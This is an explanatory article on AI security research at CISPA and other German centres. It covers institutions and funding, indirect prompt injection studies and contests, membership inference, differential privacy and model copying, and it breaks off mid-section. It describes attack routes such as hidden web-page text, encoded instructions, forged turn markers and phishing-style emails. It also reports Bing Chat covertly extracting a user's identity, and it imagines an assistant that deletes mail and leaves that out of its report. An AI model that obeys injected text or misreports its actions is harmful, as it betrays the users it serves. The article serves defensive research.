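# Machine learning security and trustworthy AI research at CISPA and other German centres

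## Which research centres are these, and what do they study?

Machine learning security studies how people can attack computer programs that learn from data, and how to defend those programs. In Germany it usually falls under "trustworthy AI", the European umbrella term for AI that is robust, secure, private, fair, transparent and under human oversight. The German researchers in this field work at CISPA, a national research centre in Saarland, at universities in Darmstadt, Munich, Berlin, Braunschweig and Bochum, and at the institutes of the Fraunhofer society. Private testing companies get involved at the last stage, when someone wants a certificate.

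### CISPA

The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security is based in Saarbrücken and belongs to the Helmholtz Association, the organisation of Germany's large state-funded research centres. CISPA says it joined the association in 2017 and became a full member, the nineteenth centre, in 2019. Theobald (2026), in *Helmholtz President Martin Keller Visits CISPA*, counts eighteen centres today. CISPA is legally a non-profit limited company owned by the Federal Republic of Germany and the state of Saarland.

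The two shareholders split the core funding 90 to 10. It came to €56.3 million in 2025, up from €47.4 million the year before, according to CISPA's annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*). Project grants added about €10.7 million. Companies contribute much less. CISPA's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists between €310,001 and €320,000 from Apple for 2025, and an unrestricted research donation of at most €30,000 from OpenAI. Company money can be a larger share of a single research group's funding. Apple, for example, is paying more than €900,000 for one CISPA project on language models for languages with little written material.

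CISPA had 705 staff in 2025, including 43 "faculty", the centre's word for scientists who each lead a research group. Seven faculty arrived that year and five left, so any list of names soon becomes outdated. The centre plans to grow to about 1,000 people and to move its Saarland staff to a single new campus in St. Ingbert in 2029, for which the state has committed up to €350 million. Klöckner (2026), in *Major funding decision*, reported in June that the federal and state governments intend to add about €45 million a year from 2029/30, on condition that the Helmholtz Association includes the sum in its regular funding. The founding director, Michael Backes, is leaving after a special audit, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported in September.

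CISPA sorts its groups into six areas, and CISPA's *Research Areas* describes each:

- Algorithmic Foundations and Cryptography: faster algorithms, and encryption that can withstand quantum computers.
- Trustworthy Information Processing: privacy guarantees, resilient machine learning, and federated learning (training a shared model without pooling everyone's data in one place).
- Reliable Security Guarantees: mathematical models of a system, with which researchers can rule out whole classes of attack.
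- Threat Detection and Defenses: finding, predicting and explaining attacks, including attacks whose makers try to evade detection.
- Secure Connected and Mobile Systems: phones, wireless links, and infrastructure such as power and water networks.
- Empirical and Behavioral Security: measurements of attacks on the web, and studies of how developers and users cope with security tools.

Most of CISPA's machine learning research falls under Trustworthy Information Processing. CISPA's *Research Groups* lists twelve faculty in that area: Adam Dziedzic, Ana-Maria Cretu, Andrew Lowy, Georgeta-Cristina Gârbacea, Jilles Vreeken, Krikamol Muandet, Mario Fritz, Rebekka Burkholz, Sebastian Stich, Wouter Lueks, Xiao Zhang and Yang Zhang. Not all of them study attacks. Stich's current project aims to reduce the energy used in training, and Burkholz leads the Apple project. Fritz coordinates ELSA, a European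 network for safe and secure AI. Two other researchers who work on attacks against learning systems, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Lea Schönherr, are listed under Threat Detection and Defenses, so a group's area only roughly indicates what it studies.

That list leaves out Franziska Boenisch, whose CISPA profile page describes her as tenure-track faculty. She and Dziedzic run the SprintML Lab, where they study how large models memorise and leak their training data. In 2025 she won a European Research Council grant of about €1.5 million over five years for work on privacy in large models.

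Much of CISPA's growth in AI comes from a separate programme for core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, which began in 2023. CISPA received about €9.8 million through it in 2025 but could not spend all of it, because the funders decided only in June of that year to make the programme permanent, at a reduced €7.35 million a year. CISPA's core mission remains cybersecurity and data protection, with AI as a well-funded addition.

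An independent international panel reviewed CISPA in June 2025 and gave it the top grade, "Outstanding", in each of three categories: scientific achievement, originality and international standing. In its own fact sheet, *Cutting-Edge Research for a Secure Digital Future*, CISPA also claims first place for computer security and cryptography in the CS rankings. That ranking counts papers at selective conferences and doesn't measure whether their findings hold up. In 2025 CISPA researchers published 264 conference papers, 81 of them at the six leading conferences for security and cryptography.

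### The other centres

Darmstadt has several overlapping institutions. The Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt is the main partner in hessian.AI, a network of universities in the state of Hesse. The university also shares researchers with DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 1988 and has sites in several cities. Kristian Kersting, whose group works on machine learning, holds posts at all three. The city also has ATHENE, a cybersecurity centre that joins the university to Fraunhofer institutes. Adi Akavia, for example, has held an ATHENE professorship at the university since January while heading a department at the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, according to TU Darmstadt's *New ATHENE Professorship for Cybersecurity* (2026).

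In Munich, the Technical University and Ludwig Maximilian University jointly run the Munich Center for Machine Learning, one of a few national AI centres that receive permanent public funding. They also run relAI, a graduate school in reliable AI for master's and doctoral students. TU Berlin hosts another of the national centres, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), where researchers work on machine learning, data management and methods for explaining what a model has learned.

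TU Braunschweig is smaller, but its computer scientists have long studied machine learning methods for detecting malicious software and how those methods fail. Ruhr University Bochum's AI research grew out of its work on cryptography and systems security. The university hosts CASA, a research cluster whose stated focus is large-scale adversaries, meaning mainly states. The Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy is also in Bochum.

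The Fraunhofer Society runs applied research institutes, which earn a good part of their budgets from contracts with companies and public bodies. The four relevant here are AISEC near Munich and SIT in Darmstadt, which work on security; IAIS near Bonn, which works on assessing AI systems; and the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, which works on explanation methods. The TÜV companies are private inspection and certification firms that grew out of nineteenth-century associations for checking steam boilers. They now inspect cars and lifts, among other things, and would like to inspect AI systems in a similar way.

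Other German groups also work in the field. For example, Valentin (2026) noted in *Resilient AI* that ScaDS.AI, the national AI centre in Dresden and Leipzig, held a workshop in September on securing large language models.

Researchers often move between these centres. Konrad Rieck built up the research on learning and security at Braunschweig before he took a chair at TU Berlin and BIFOLD. According to her curriculum vitae at CISPA, Boenisch was a doctoral student at the Free University of Berlin and a research associate at Fraunhofer AISEC from 2019 to 2022, then went to the Vector Institute in Toronto, and joined CISPA in 2023. Another CISPA faculty member moved to TU Munich in 2025, and CISPA now has a branch there, as well as in Hannover, Dortmund and Stuttgart. A label such as "a Braunschweig result" or "a CISPA result" therefore refers to where the researchers worked when they wrote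 the paper, which is often not where they work now.

### The basic vocabulary

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank" does the same thing on a much smaller scale. To produce a whole answer, the software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, hundreds of times.

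The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Developers set the weights by training. They run the model on examples, measure how far its output is from the right one, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. These examples are called the training data. For a spam filter, they would be old e-mails that users either marked as junk or kept. Large language models learn from a large part of the public web. Their developers then add safety training, in which the model learns from examples and ratings to refuse certain requests.

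Developers train a diffusion model to make images by adding random noise to pictures and having the model learn to predict that noise so that it can be subtracted. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, like the static on an old television, and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt such as "a red bicycle in the snow".

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A bicycle lock that stops a passer-by with bare hands probably won't stop two people with an angle grinder, so calling it secure means little without saying against whom. The same is true of AI systems, and many disagreements in the field turn out to be about the threat model.

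Threat models often distinguish between white-box access, where the attacker can see the model's weights, and black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. White-box access is a large advantage because the attacker can calculate directly how each small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate this from many queries, or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone has white-box access to it.

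An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a stop sign with a few well-placed stickers, which a human driver still reads as a stop sign and a car's camera software takes for a speed limit. Written out for a model $f$ that sorts inputs into classes, and an input $x$ that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

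$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

The double bars stand for a measure of the change's size, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on it. The measure and the limit are both part of the threat model. A model that withstands every change below one limit may fail just above it or under a different measure of size (stickers change a few pixels a lot, faint noise changes all of them a little). The change also has to be calculated, because random noise of the same size usually does no harm.

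A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training forbids. For example, a chat assistant may refuse to tell a user how to steal a car, but give the instructions when the user asks for a scene in a novel in which an experienced thief explains the job to his nephew. Here the user is the attacker, and the harm falls on other people. In other attacks on the same assistant the user is the victim, which is one more reason to state the threat model first.

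### Security and alignment

All but the first few of these definitions involve an attacker. Security research usually assumes one, meaning a person outside the system who is pursuing a goal of their own. Alignment research covers the wider problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is attacking it.

If a company gives an AI assistant access to its staff's e-mail, a security researcher would ask whether a stranger could write a message that makes the assistant forward confidential files. An alignment researcher would want to know that too, but would also ask what could go wrong with no outsider involved. For example, when a manager tells the assistant to tidy up the inbox, it might delete messages the manager would have wanted to keep, and then not mention this in its report.

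Research is easier in one respect when there is an attacker, because the attacker's goal provides a test. If the attacker wants to steal files, for example, researchers can count how often the files are stolen. Without an attacker, someone first has to specify what the developers and users intended, and those intentions are often vague or in conflict.

Still, the two fields overlap. A jailbreak is an attack that defeats safety training, which is an attempt at alignment. A proof that input changes below a certain size cannot alter a model's answer covers accidental changes as well as malicious ones. Researchers in AI control, a branch of alignment research, borrow the security method and treat the model itself as the possible attacker. But a model that resists every outside attack is not necessarily aligned, since it could still give its own user a false report about the inbox.

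Security and safety are even harder to tell apart in German, where *Sicherheit* means both. For example, Yang Zhang and colleagues in Birmingham have a project titled "Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification" in English, which CISPA describes in German as work on checking *Sicherheitsgarantien* in AI systems. From the German alone, a reader could not tell whether these are guarantees against attackers, accidents, or both.

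## How can text on a web page take control of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant that reads web pages or e-mail for its user may follow instructions that a stranger has written into them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim, and the attacker never has to interact with the assistant directly.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the attack and gave the first systematic account of it in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). The team came from Saarland University, the company sequire technology and CISPA. Sahar Abdelnabi, then at CISPA, later moved to Microsoft and then to Tübingen. She is an author of all the main follow-up studies in this section, most of them with CISPA's Mario Fritz.

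### From web page to unwanted action

An AI assistant that reads web pages consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gathers text, passes it to the model and acts on the output. It usually joins the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request and whatever text it has fetched. Software then splits the combined text into a single sequence of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model works with.

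Developers add markers to the model's input to show where the user's turn begins or where a document starts. These markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and they work only because the model was trained with them, so they make some continuations more likely but don't rule any out. If a sentence in a fetched document reads like a request, the model may well continue as if the user had made it.

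Here is an invented and harmless case.

1. Anna asks her assistant for the opening hours of a pottery museum. The assistant can read web pages and write to her calendar.
2. The program downloads the museum's page and reduces it to plain text. Somebody at the museum has added a line in white letters on the white background. It asks AI assistants to enter the summer fair in the reader's calendar. Anna's browser would show her nothing there, but in the plain text it is a line like any other.
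3. The program puts its standing instructions, Anna's question and the museum's text into one row and passes the row to the model.
4. The model computes a continuation. Its training contained a great many requests followed by their fulfilment, so a continuation that includes the calendar entry is fairly probable. The output has the opening hours in it and also, in a fixed format, a command to create the entry.
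5. The program recognises the format and runs the command. It can check that the command is well formed, but it has no record of whose sentence led to it.

Anna gets the right opening hours, but the answer also mentions a July fair she has never heard of. If the hidden line had asked for her latest e-mails, and the assistant could send mail, the same five steps would have led to their theft. Greshake and colleagues compare this to a computer that runs any program it comes across, because it is hard for such an assistant to read a text without following instructions in it.

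### What the 2023 paper showed

Attackers can get such a line in front of a model in several ways. Greshake and colleagues call a route passive if the attacker leaves the text where an assistant is likely to fetch it, such as a web page pushed up the search results, a social media post or a public code repository. On an active route, the attacker sends the text, most simply by e-mail. Users can also deliver it themselves, for example when they copy a passage from a website that secretly adds words to it and paste it into a chat. On any of these routes, attackers can disguise the text by putting it in an image, encoding it so that a filter misses it but the model can still decode it, or planting one short line that makes the assistant fetch a longer text elsewhere.

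The researchers tried their attacks on three kinds of system. The first was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers hid instructions in pages stored on their own computers so that the public would not encounter them. The second was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. The third was a set of small assistants that the team built on OpenAI's models, with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up addresses and keeping notes.

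They sorted the possible harms into six classes and demonstrated at least one attack in each:

| Class of harm | What happened in the demonstration | System |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant drew the user's real name out of them and built it into a link for the attacker | Bing Chat, purpose-built assistant |
| Fraud | The assistant announced a gift-card win and asked the user to verify their account | Bing Chat |
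| Malware | The assistant recommended a malicious link | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The assistant mailed the injected text on to the contacts in the address book, like a computer worm | Purpose-built assistant |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetched new orders from the attacker's server, or saved the injected text in its notes and fell for it again in the next session | Purpose-built assistant |
| Intrusion | Text in an imported code package influenced the code suggestions | GitHub Copilot |
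| Manipulated content | The assistant gave false summaries, left out a newspaper, and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The assistant got stuck in pointless background work or garbled its own search queries | Bing Chat |

The attacker often had to state only the goal. In one session, the attacker used injected text to tell Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but suggested no technique or topic. Bing Chat asked the user about plans for the next day, then about work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name.

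Bing Chat also had a filter that ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text got through when it came from a web page. Microsoft had apparently built the filter on the assumption that the user would be the attacker.

The Copilot result was the weakest. The attack worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The paper gives no success rates for any of its attacks. The researchers report that their first drafts often worked, even with spelling mistakes, but they didn't measure how often an attack would succeed with other users asking other questions. They also didn't test whether a search engine would pick up the attacker's page, since they planted nothing on the public web.

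### Measuring whether models keep instructions and data apart

Websites had a similar problem in the 1990s, when attackers found that they could type database commands into a site's forms and the database would run them. Programmers can now send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Modern processors can likewise mark a region of memory as data that the machine must not execute. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, noted that language models have no comparable safeguard, and proposed a way to measure how well a given model separates the two anyway.

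They describe a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task $s$, some data $d$, and a short extra request $x$, which they call the probe. Put the probe among the data, then among the instructions, and compare the answers:

$$\operatorname{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the two sets of likely answers differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just joins its two inputs together would answer the same way both times and score zero.

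Nobody can compute this exactly because a model has too many possible answers. The researchers therefore used probes with a telltale one-word answer. In one test item, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch sounds positive or negative, and the probe asks for the English word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the response, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are placed among the data, counting only those it answers when they are placed among the instructions.

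On 9,160 such items, nine models scored between 13% (Microsoft's small Phi-3) and 73% (Google's Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 21%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 57%. Within a model family, the more capable model usually did worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that weaker models have trouble doing two tasks at once and so skip the probe, while stronger models do both.

They then tried to fix the problem. Telling GPT-4 in its prompt which part to obey raised its score to 95%, but the same approach raised the average of the seven open models only from 38% to 53%. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, brought the open models to about 96%. But it also made them less useful. When a probe appeared among the instructions, where answering it was correct, they answered 68% of the time before fine-tuning and only 50% afterwards. For Llama-2 the figure fell from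 83% to 17%.

GPT-4's score may be inflated because the model helped write the test items, and even at 95% it answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. The researchers also had to put the data in the field for user messages, where chat models are trained to follow instructions. The probes are undisguised trivia questions, so although a low score is a concern, a high one doesn't show that a model would withstand an attacker.

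### Detecting that a model has left its task

Another option is to monitor an unmodified model for signs that its task has changed. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) does this using the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces while processing text. Its tool, TaskTracker, records the activations at the last token after the user's request alone, and again after the request together with the fetched document. It subtracts the first set from the second, and a simple classifier uses the difference to detect whether the document contained an instruction.

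The researchers trained TaskTracker's classifier only on harmless examples, such as trivia questions inserted into encyclopaedia paragraphs, then tested it on malicious requests and jailbreaks. On six open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion weights, it reached an AUC of 0.99 or more at the best layers. An AUC of 0.99 means that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time. On a harder, unpublished set of about 13,000 examples, with long documents, several languages and subtler wording, the AUC was 0.93. A commercial classifier trained on material similar to this harder set reached 0.96, and TaskTracker reached 0.99 after the researchers retrained it on such material too.

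An advantage of the method is that nobody needs to define what a malicious instruction looks like. Any instruction in the document counts as a fault, because the user didn't give it. But the detector needs access to the activations, so it suits companies that run their own model or are willing to run a second, open one as a stand-in. The researchers also say they don't know exactly what the activations capture. They tried only two disguises aimed at the detector itself, including text claiming that the new instruction was a step in the user's task. Neither fooled the detector, but two attempts by its inventors are a limited test.

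### Two public contests

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to make it look better than it is, because real attackers adapt to the defence. Contests with prizes are one way to get people to adapt their attacks during testing.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of the two competitions, which researchers from ETH Zurich, CISPA, Microsoft and elsewhere held at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Teams first built defences around GPT-3.5 or Llama-2, each of which had a secret six-character string in its system prompt. A defence could include extra instructions, a filter written in ordinary code and a second language model that edited the answers. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for other questions, which left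 44 of 72. The teams then attacked one another's defences in about 137,000 conversations. Only 4% of these conversations extracted the secret, but every one of the 44 defences leaked it at least once.

Filters did badly even though their builders knew which six characters to protect. Attackers got the models to describe the characters piece by piece in forms that the filters let pass. The three winning defences all planted false secrets as decoys, but attackers learned to collect the decoys and rule them out. Persistence also helped attackers, as about 15% of the successful conversations had four or more messages from the attacker, compared with 6% of the others.

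The contest is only indirect evidence about web pages and e-mail, however, because the attackers were the users. They could chat back and forth and see every answer, which someone who hides a line in a web page usually can't.

The second contest came much closer to that situation. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) simulated an e-mail assistant that could read a mailbox and send mail. Participants could only send the mailbox a message. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail or answer a question about a project. An attack succeeded if the participant's message was among the e-mails the assistant read, got past the defences, and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest version, that message had to include a profit forecast from someone else's e-mail. The organisers chose e-mail because people had shown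 that such attacks worked on real products. In 2025 Microsoft registered a flaw in its 365 Copilot, CVE-2025-32711, that allowed such an injection by e-mail.

Participants knew which defences they faced and how these worked in principle. There were four, which the organisers also tried in combination:

- Spotlighting marks the fetched text, for instance by replacing every space with a random string, and tells the model not to obey anything marked in this way.
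- Prompt Shield is a commercial Microsoft classifier that looks for suspicious wording.
- An LLM judge is a second language model, which gets the e-mail and decides whether it contains an attack.
- TaskTracker is the activation detector described above.

Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two rounds. In the first round, fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded from start to finish. Attackers faced a trade-off because wording plain enough to steer the model was often plain enough for a detector to notice. The assistant sent mail in response to 19% of the e-mails that a detector flagged, compared with 4% of those that no detector flagged.

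A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when attackers can retry freely, so the organisers also counted the teams that eventually got through. In the hardest scenario, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried beat the text classifier, 53% beat spotlighting, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the LLM judge. With all the defences combined, 17% succeeded. Averaged over the scenarios, teams that beat the classifier needed about 90 attempts before their first success, and those that beat the judge needed about 500, which a program could make in minutes.

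TaskTracker's results in the contest are a useful correction to its AUC. The version built on Phi-3 caught 76% of the first-round e-mails that had made the assistant send mail. Versions built on newer models did better, catching 88% and 95% in the first round and more than 99% in the second. The text classifier caught 60% to 68% in the first round and fewer than half in the second, partly because the attacks often looked like ordinary office mail. One successful entry was a friendly note from a stressed colleague who offered pizza and beer in return for a small favour.

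In the second round, nobody got past the full set of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant. The organisers had strengthened everything at once, so they can't say which change was responsible. The contest's main limitation is that almost all of it involved getting one kind of assistant to send one e-mail.

### How newer models do

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the collected attacks on models that had not been part of the contest. They counted how often each model made the forbidden call to the e-mail tool with no detector in place, so these rates are not comparable with the 1% from the contest. GPT-4o made the call in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, and GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high in 23%. Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection, made it in 32%.

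Two of these models had looked almost safe on older test sets, where fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign and at most 0.2% against GPT-5. Up to 22% succeeded against GPT-4o, still well below 58%. Those sets contain between 100 and 1,000 attacks, mostly built from a few templates, which a model can learn to recognise. The e-mail attacks also worked in other settings. When the researchers reworded them to make GPT-4o delete calendar entries, 45% succeeded, and 37% did in a simple coding assistant.

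The researchers tested the most recent models in the paper with new attacks. They had GPT-5.4 sort the successful tricks into twelve families and write 500 new e-mails based on them. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and only 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. That is a large improvement on GPT-4o if the two tests are about equally hard, which nobody has checked. The success rates are also lower bounds, because any contestant would have revised the e-mails that failed, and nobody did so here. None of these models is OpenAI's strongest today. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap with data from the two other large contests on indirect injection reported in 2026, because the organisers of one released no attacks and those of the other released only a weaker subset.

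### Is the flaw structural?

Greshake and colleagues doubted in 2023 that anyone would find a foolproof fix, and Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution will probably need a new architecture. The flaw is structural in that the models in these studies have no channel that only the user and the developer can write to. The best teams in the e-mail contest exploited this by forging the markers that show where a user's turn begins. The organisers later stripped such markers out of incoming mail, but an attacker can still imitate a user's turn in ordinary words.

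Training may still help. Zverev and colleagues expected that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem, and the models of 2024 seemed to bear this out. Later results are more favourable to training. GPT-4o-mini, which was trained to rank instructions by their source, was harder to attack in the contest than Phi-3, and the newer GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o. However, these models differ in so many other ways that the organisers decline to name a cause. The evidence is consistent with training making the flaw rarer without removing it, and whether that is enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets.

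*ASIDE* (2025) is one proposal for building the separation of instructions and data into the model, but this would not fully solve the problem. The separation is harder to define than in a database, where a programmer knows in advance that the name field of a form contains a name and never a command. A user may tell an assistant to "do what my landlord's e-mail asks", and the assistant is then supposed to act on instructions in an e-mail. Real mail is also full of instructions, most of them meant for the human reader. In their report on the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore suggest that a defence should check whom a sentence addresses, which actions fit the current task, and whether the user asked for the action in question. These checks require interpretation, so a fixed boundary between two kinds of input can't replace them. Such a boundary also wouldn't help against a web page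 that contains lies but no instructions.

### Training the model or restricting the agent

The defences so far try to stop the model from following instructions planted in a web page, or to detect when it has. A different approach accepts that the model will sometimes follow them, and limits what the program around it may do. Engineers usually call a model with such tools an agent. In their work on task drift, Abdelnabi and colleagues mention such designs, including AirGapAgent, which gives an assistant access only to the data that the current task requires.

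In Anna's case, the program could decide before fetching any page that a question about opening hours needs no access to the calendar. The hidden line might still cause the model to produce the command, but the program would not run it. Clever wording wouldn't help the attacker, because the program's decision doesn't depend on the page's text. The same rule would have stopped every successful attack in the e-mail contest, because the simulated users only asked for summaries and answers, which don't require sending mail.

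This is a stronger kind of protection than detection, even at the 99.8% rate that the combined detectors achieved on the first round's attacks, but it limits what the assistant can do. If Anna asks it to deal with her inbox, it has to read strangers' mail and send replies in the same task, and a simple rule can't tell a wanted reply from an unwanted one. The program could ask her to confirm each message, but people who confirm forty messages a day soon stop reading them. Such restrictions also don't prevent false summaries, because the assistant must still be allowed to summarize.

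Neither contest tested this kind of restriction, so the results above don't show how much less useful it would make an assistant. An assistant with a narrow job, such as answering questions about a mailbox, would probably lose little, and the case for restricting it is strong. An assistant that has to act on what it reads still depends on the model's training and on detectors, and determined contestants got past both.

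## What can an attacker learn or copy by querying a model?

With enough of a model's answers, an attacker may be able to find out whose records a company used to train it, or train a copy of the model. The attacker needs only black-box access, and the queries can look like those of a paying customer.

### Was this record in the training data?

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one disease to work out the right dose of a medicine. Anyone who can tell that a man's record was in the training data learns that he has the disease. Researchers call this attack membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) first used it against machine learning models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

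The attacker must already have the man's record, and learns only whether the hospital trained on it. The model can also reveal general facts, such as that people with a certain gene need a lower dose. These facts also apply to people the hospital never treated, and a model that did not reveal them would be useless. Membership inference is about the extra risk that a person takes on by being in the training data.

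The attack relies mainly on overfitting. A model with many weights and few training examples can fit them almost one by one, including quirks that no other record shares. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and training pushes the probability of the right class towards 1 for the records in the training set. For a new record, only the general patterns help, so the model tends to spread its probability more evenly.

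The attacker still has to decide how high a probability suggests that a record was in the training data. They can't work this out from the target model alone, because they don't know any of its training records. So they train a "shadow model" for a similar task on half of their own data and hold back the rest. For this model, they know exactly which records are members.

Here is an invented case with ten records. The shadow model's highest probability was 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.72 for the five records in its training data, and 0.94, 0.83, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.52 for the five that the attacker held back. The attacker can now try out thresholds:

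| Threshold | Members above it | Non-members above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of flagged records that are members, and recall is the share of members that the attacker flags. An attacker who chooses a threshold of 0.90 sends the man's record to the hospital's model, sees that the highest probability it returns is 0.96, and concludes that he was a patient.

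The precision of 0.80 depends on half of the records being members. In a group of 10,000 people that included 100 patients, the same threshold would flag 80 patients and 1,980 others, so only about 4% of the people flagged would be patients.

Shokri and colleagues trained several shadow models and replaced the single threshold with one classifier per class, each trained to tell members from non-members. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's cloud service had built from 10,000 shopping records each, and 74% against Amazon's service. On hospital discharge records it was above 70%.

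### Fewer assumptions

That attacker needed data resembling the target's, and either knowledge of how the target was built or access to the service that had built it. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) removed these requirements step by step. All but one of the team worked at CISPA.

| Attacker | Shadow models | Must know the target's structure | Must have similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
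| Shokri and colleagues | several | yes | yes |
| ML-Leaks, attacker 1 | one | no | yes |
| ML-Leaks, attacker 2 | one | no | no |
| ML-Leaks, attacker 3 | none | no | no |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack reached a precision and recall of 0.95 each with a single shadow model, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 with ten shadow models and 100 attack classifiers. The researchers then trained the shadow model on newsgroup posts and used it to attack the photograph model, and precision and recall were still 0.94 and 0.93. The attack transfers because it uses only the three highest probabilities in each answer, and an overconfident model can produce similar probabilities for posts and photographs.

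An attacker without a shadow model sends the target model random inputs, such as pictures made of random pixels, which are almost certainly not in its training data. Setting the threshold so that only the top 10% of these inputs exceed it worked well on most of the data sets, but no fixed threshold, such as 50%, did.

The CIFAR-100 figures, however, come from a heavily overfitted model. It classified only 22% of new photographs correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on its training photographs. Few companies would sell such a model. On a set of census records, where the gap was only two points, the attack did no better than random guessing. *ML-Leaks* therefore shows that an attacker needs very little knowledge to exploit an overfitted model, but it doesn't show that most models leak this badly. Some commercial models did at the time, including one that Google's service had trained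 on shopping data, on which the attack reached a precision of 0.90.

Salem and colleagues also tried a low-overhead defence, dropout, which disables randomly chosen connections in the network during training and so makes it harder for the network to fit individual records. On CIFAR-100 it cut the attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61, while the model's accuracy fell only from 22% to 21%. But dropout doesn't guarantee protection for any particular person, because a few people's unusual records can remain easy to detect even when the attack's average performance is close to chance.

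### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy does make a promise to each person. Take a training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness, and two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible resulting models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

In words, adding or removing one person's record barely changes how likely any outcome is. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits the change, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one that limits the size of an adversarial change.

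Epsilon limits what membership inference can achieve. If $\delta$ is zero and the attacker initially thinks the man's record is as likely to be in the data as not, no attack can justify more than $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ confidence that it is there. That bound is 52.5% for an epsilon of 0.1 and 73% for an epsilon of 1. For an epsilon of 8 it is 99.97%, which is almost no limit. Real attacks usually fall well short of the bound, but relying on that again means relying on experience rather than proof.

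Developers usually get the guarantee by changing how the model is trained. At every step, they limit how far any single record can move the weights, then add enough random noise to mask a contribution of that size. The noise also obscures patterns that only a few records share, so accuracy falls, often most for rare diseases or small groups of people. With more data, the same noise reduces accuracy less. Training is also slower because each record must be handled separately. The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If the developer counts entries rather than patients, a patient with twenty entries gets a guarantee up to twenty times weaker.

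Large models, the subject of Franziska Boenisch's European grant at CISPA, are harder to protect because they are trained in two stages. A developer first trains the model on text or pictures from the web, and a customer such as a hospital then fine-tunes it on private records. If only the hospital adds noise, the guarantee covers its patients but not the people whose data the developer collected from the web.

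### Copying a model through its answers

Differential privacy does not stop an attacker from copying a whole model, because the copy relies on general patterns, which the added noise is meant to preserve, rather than on any single record. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), by researchers at CISPA and the neighbouring Max Planck Institute for Informatics, showed that such an attacker needs to know very little.

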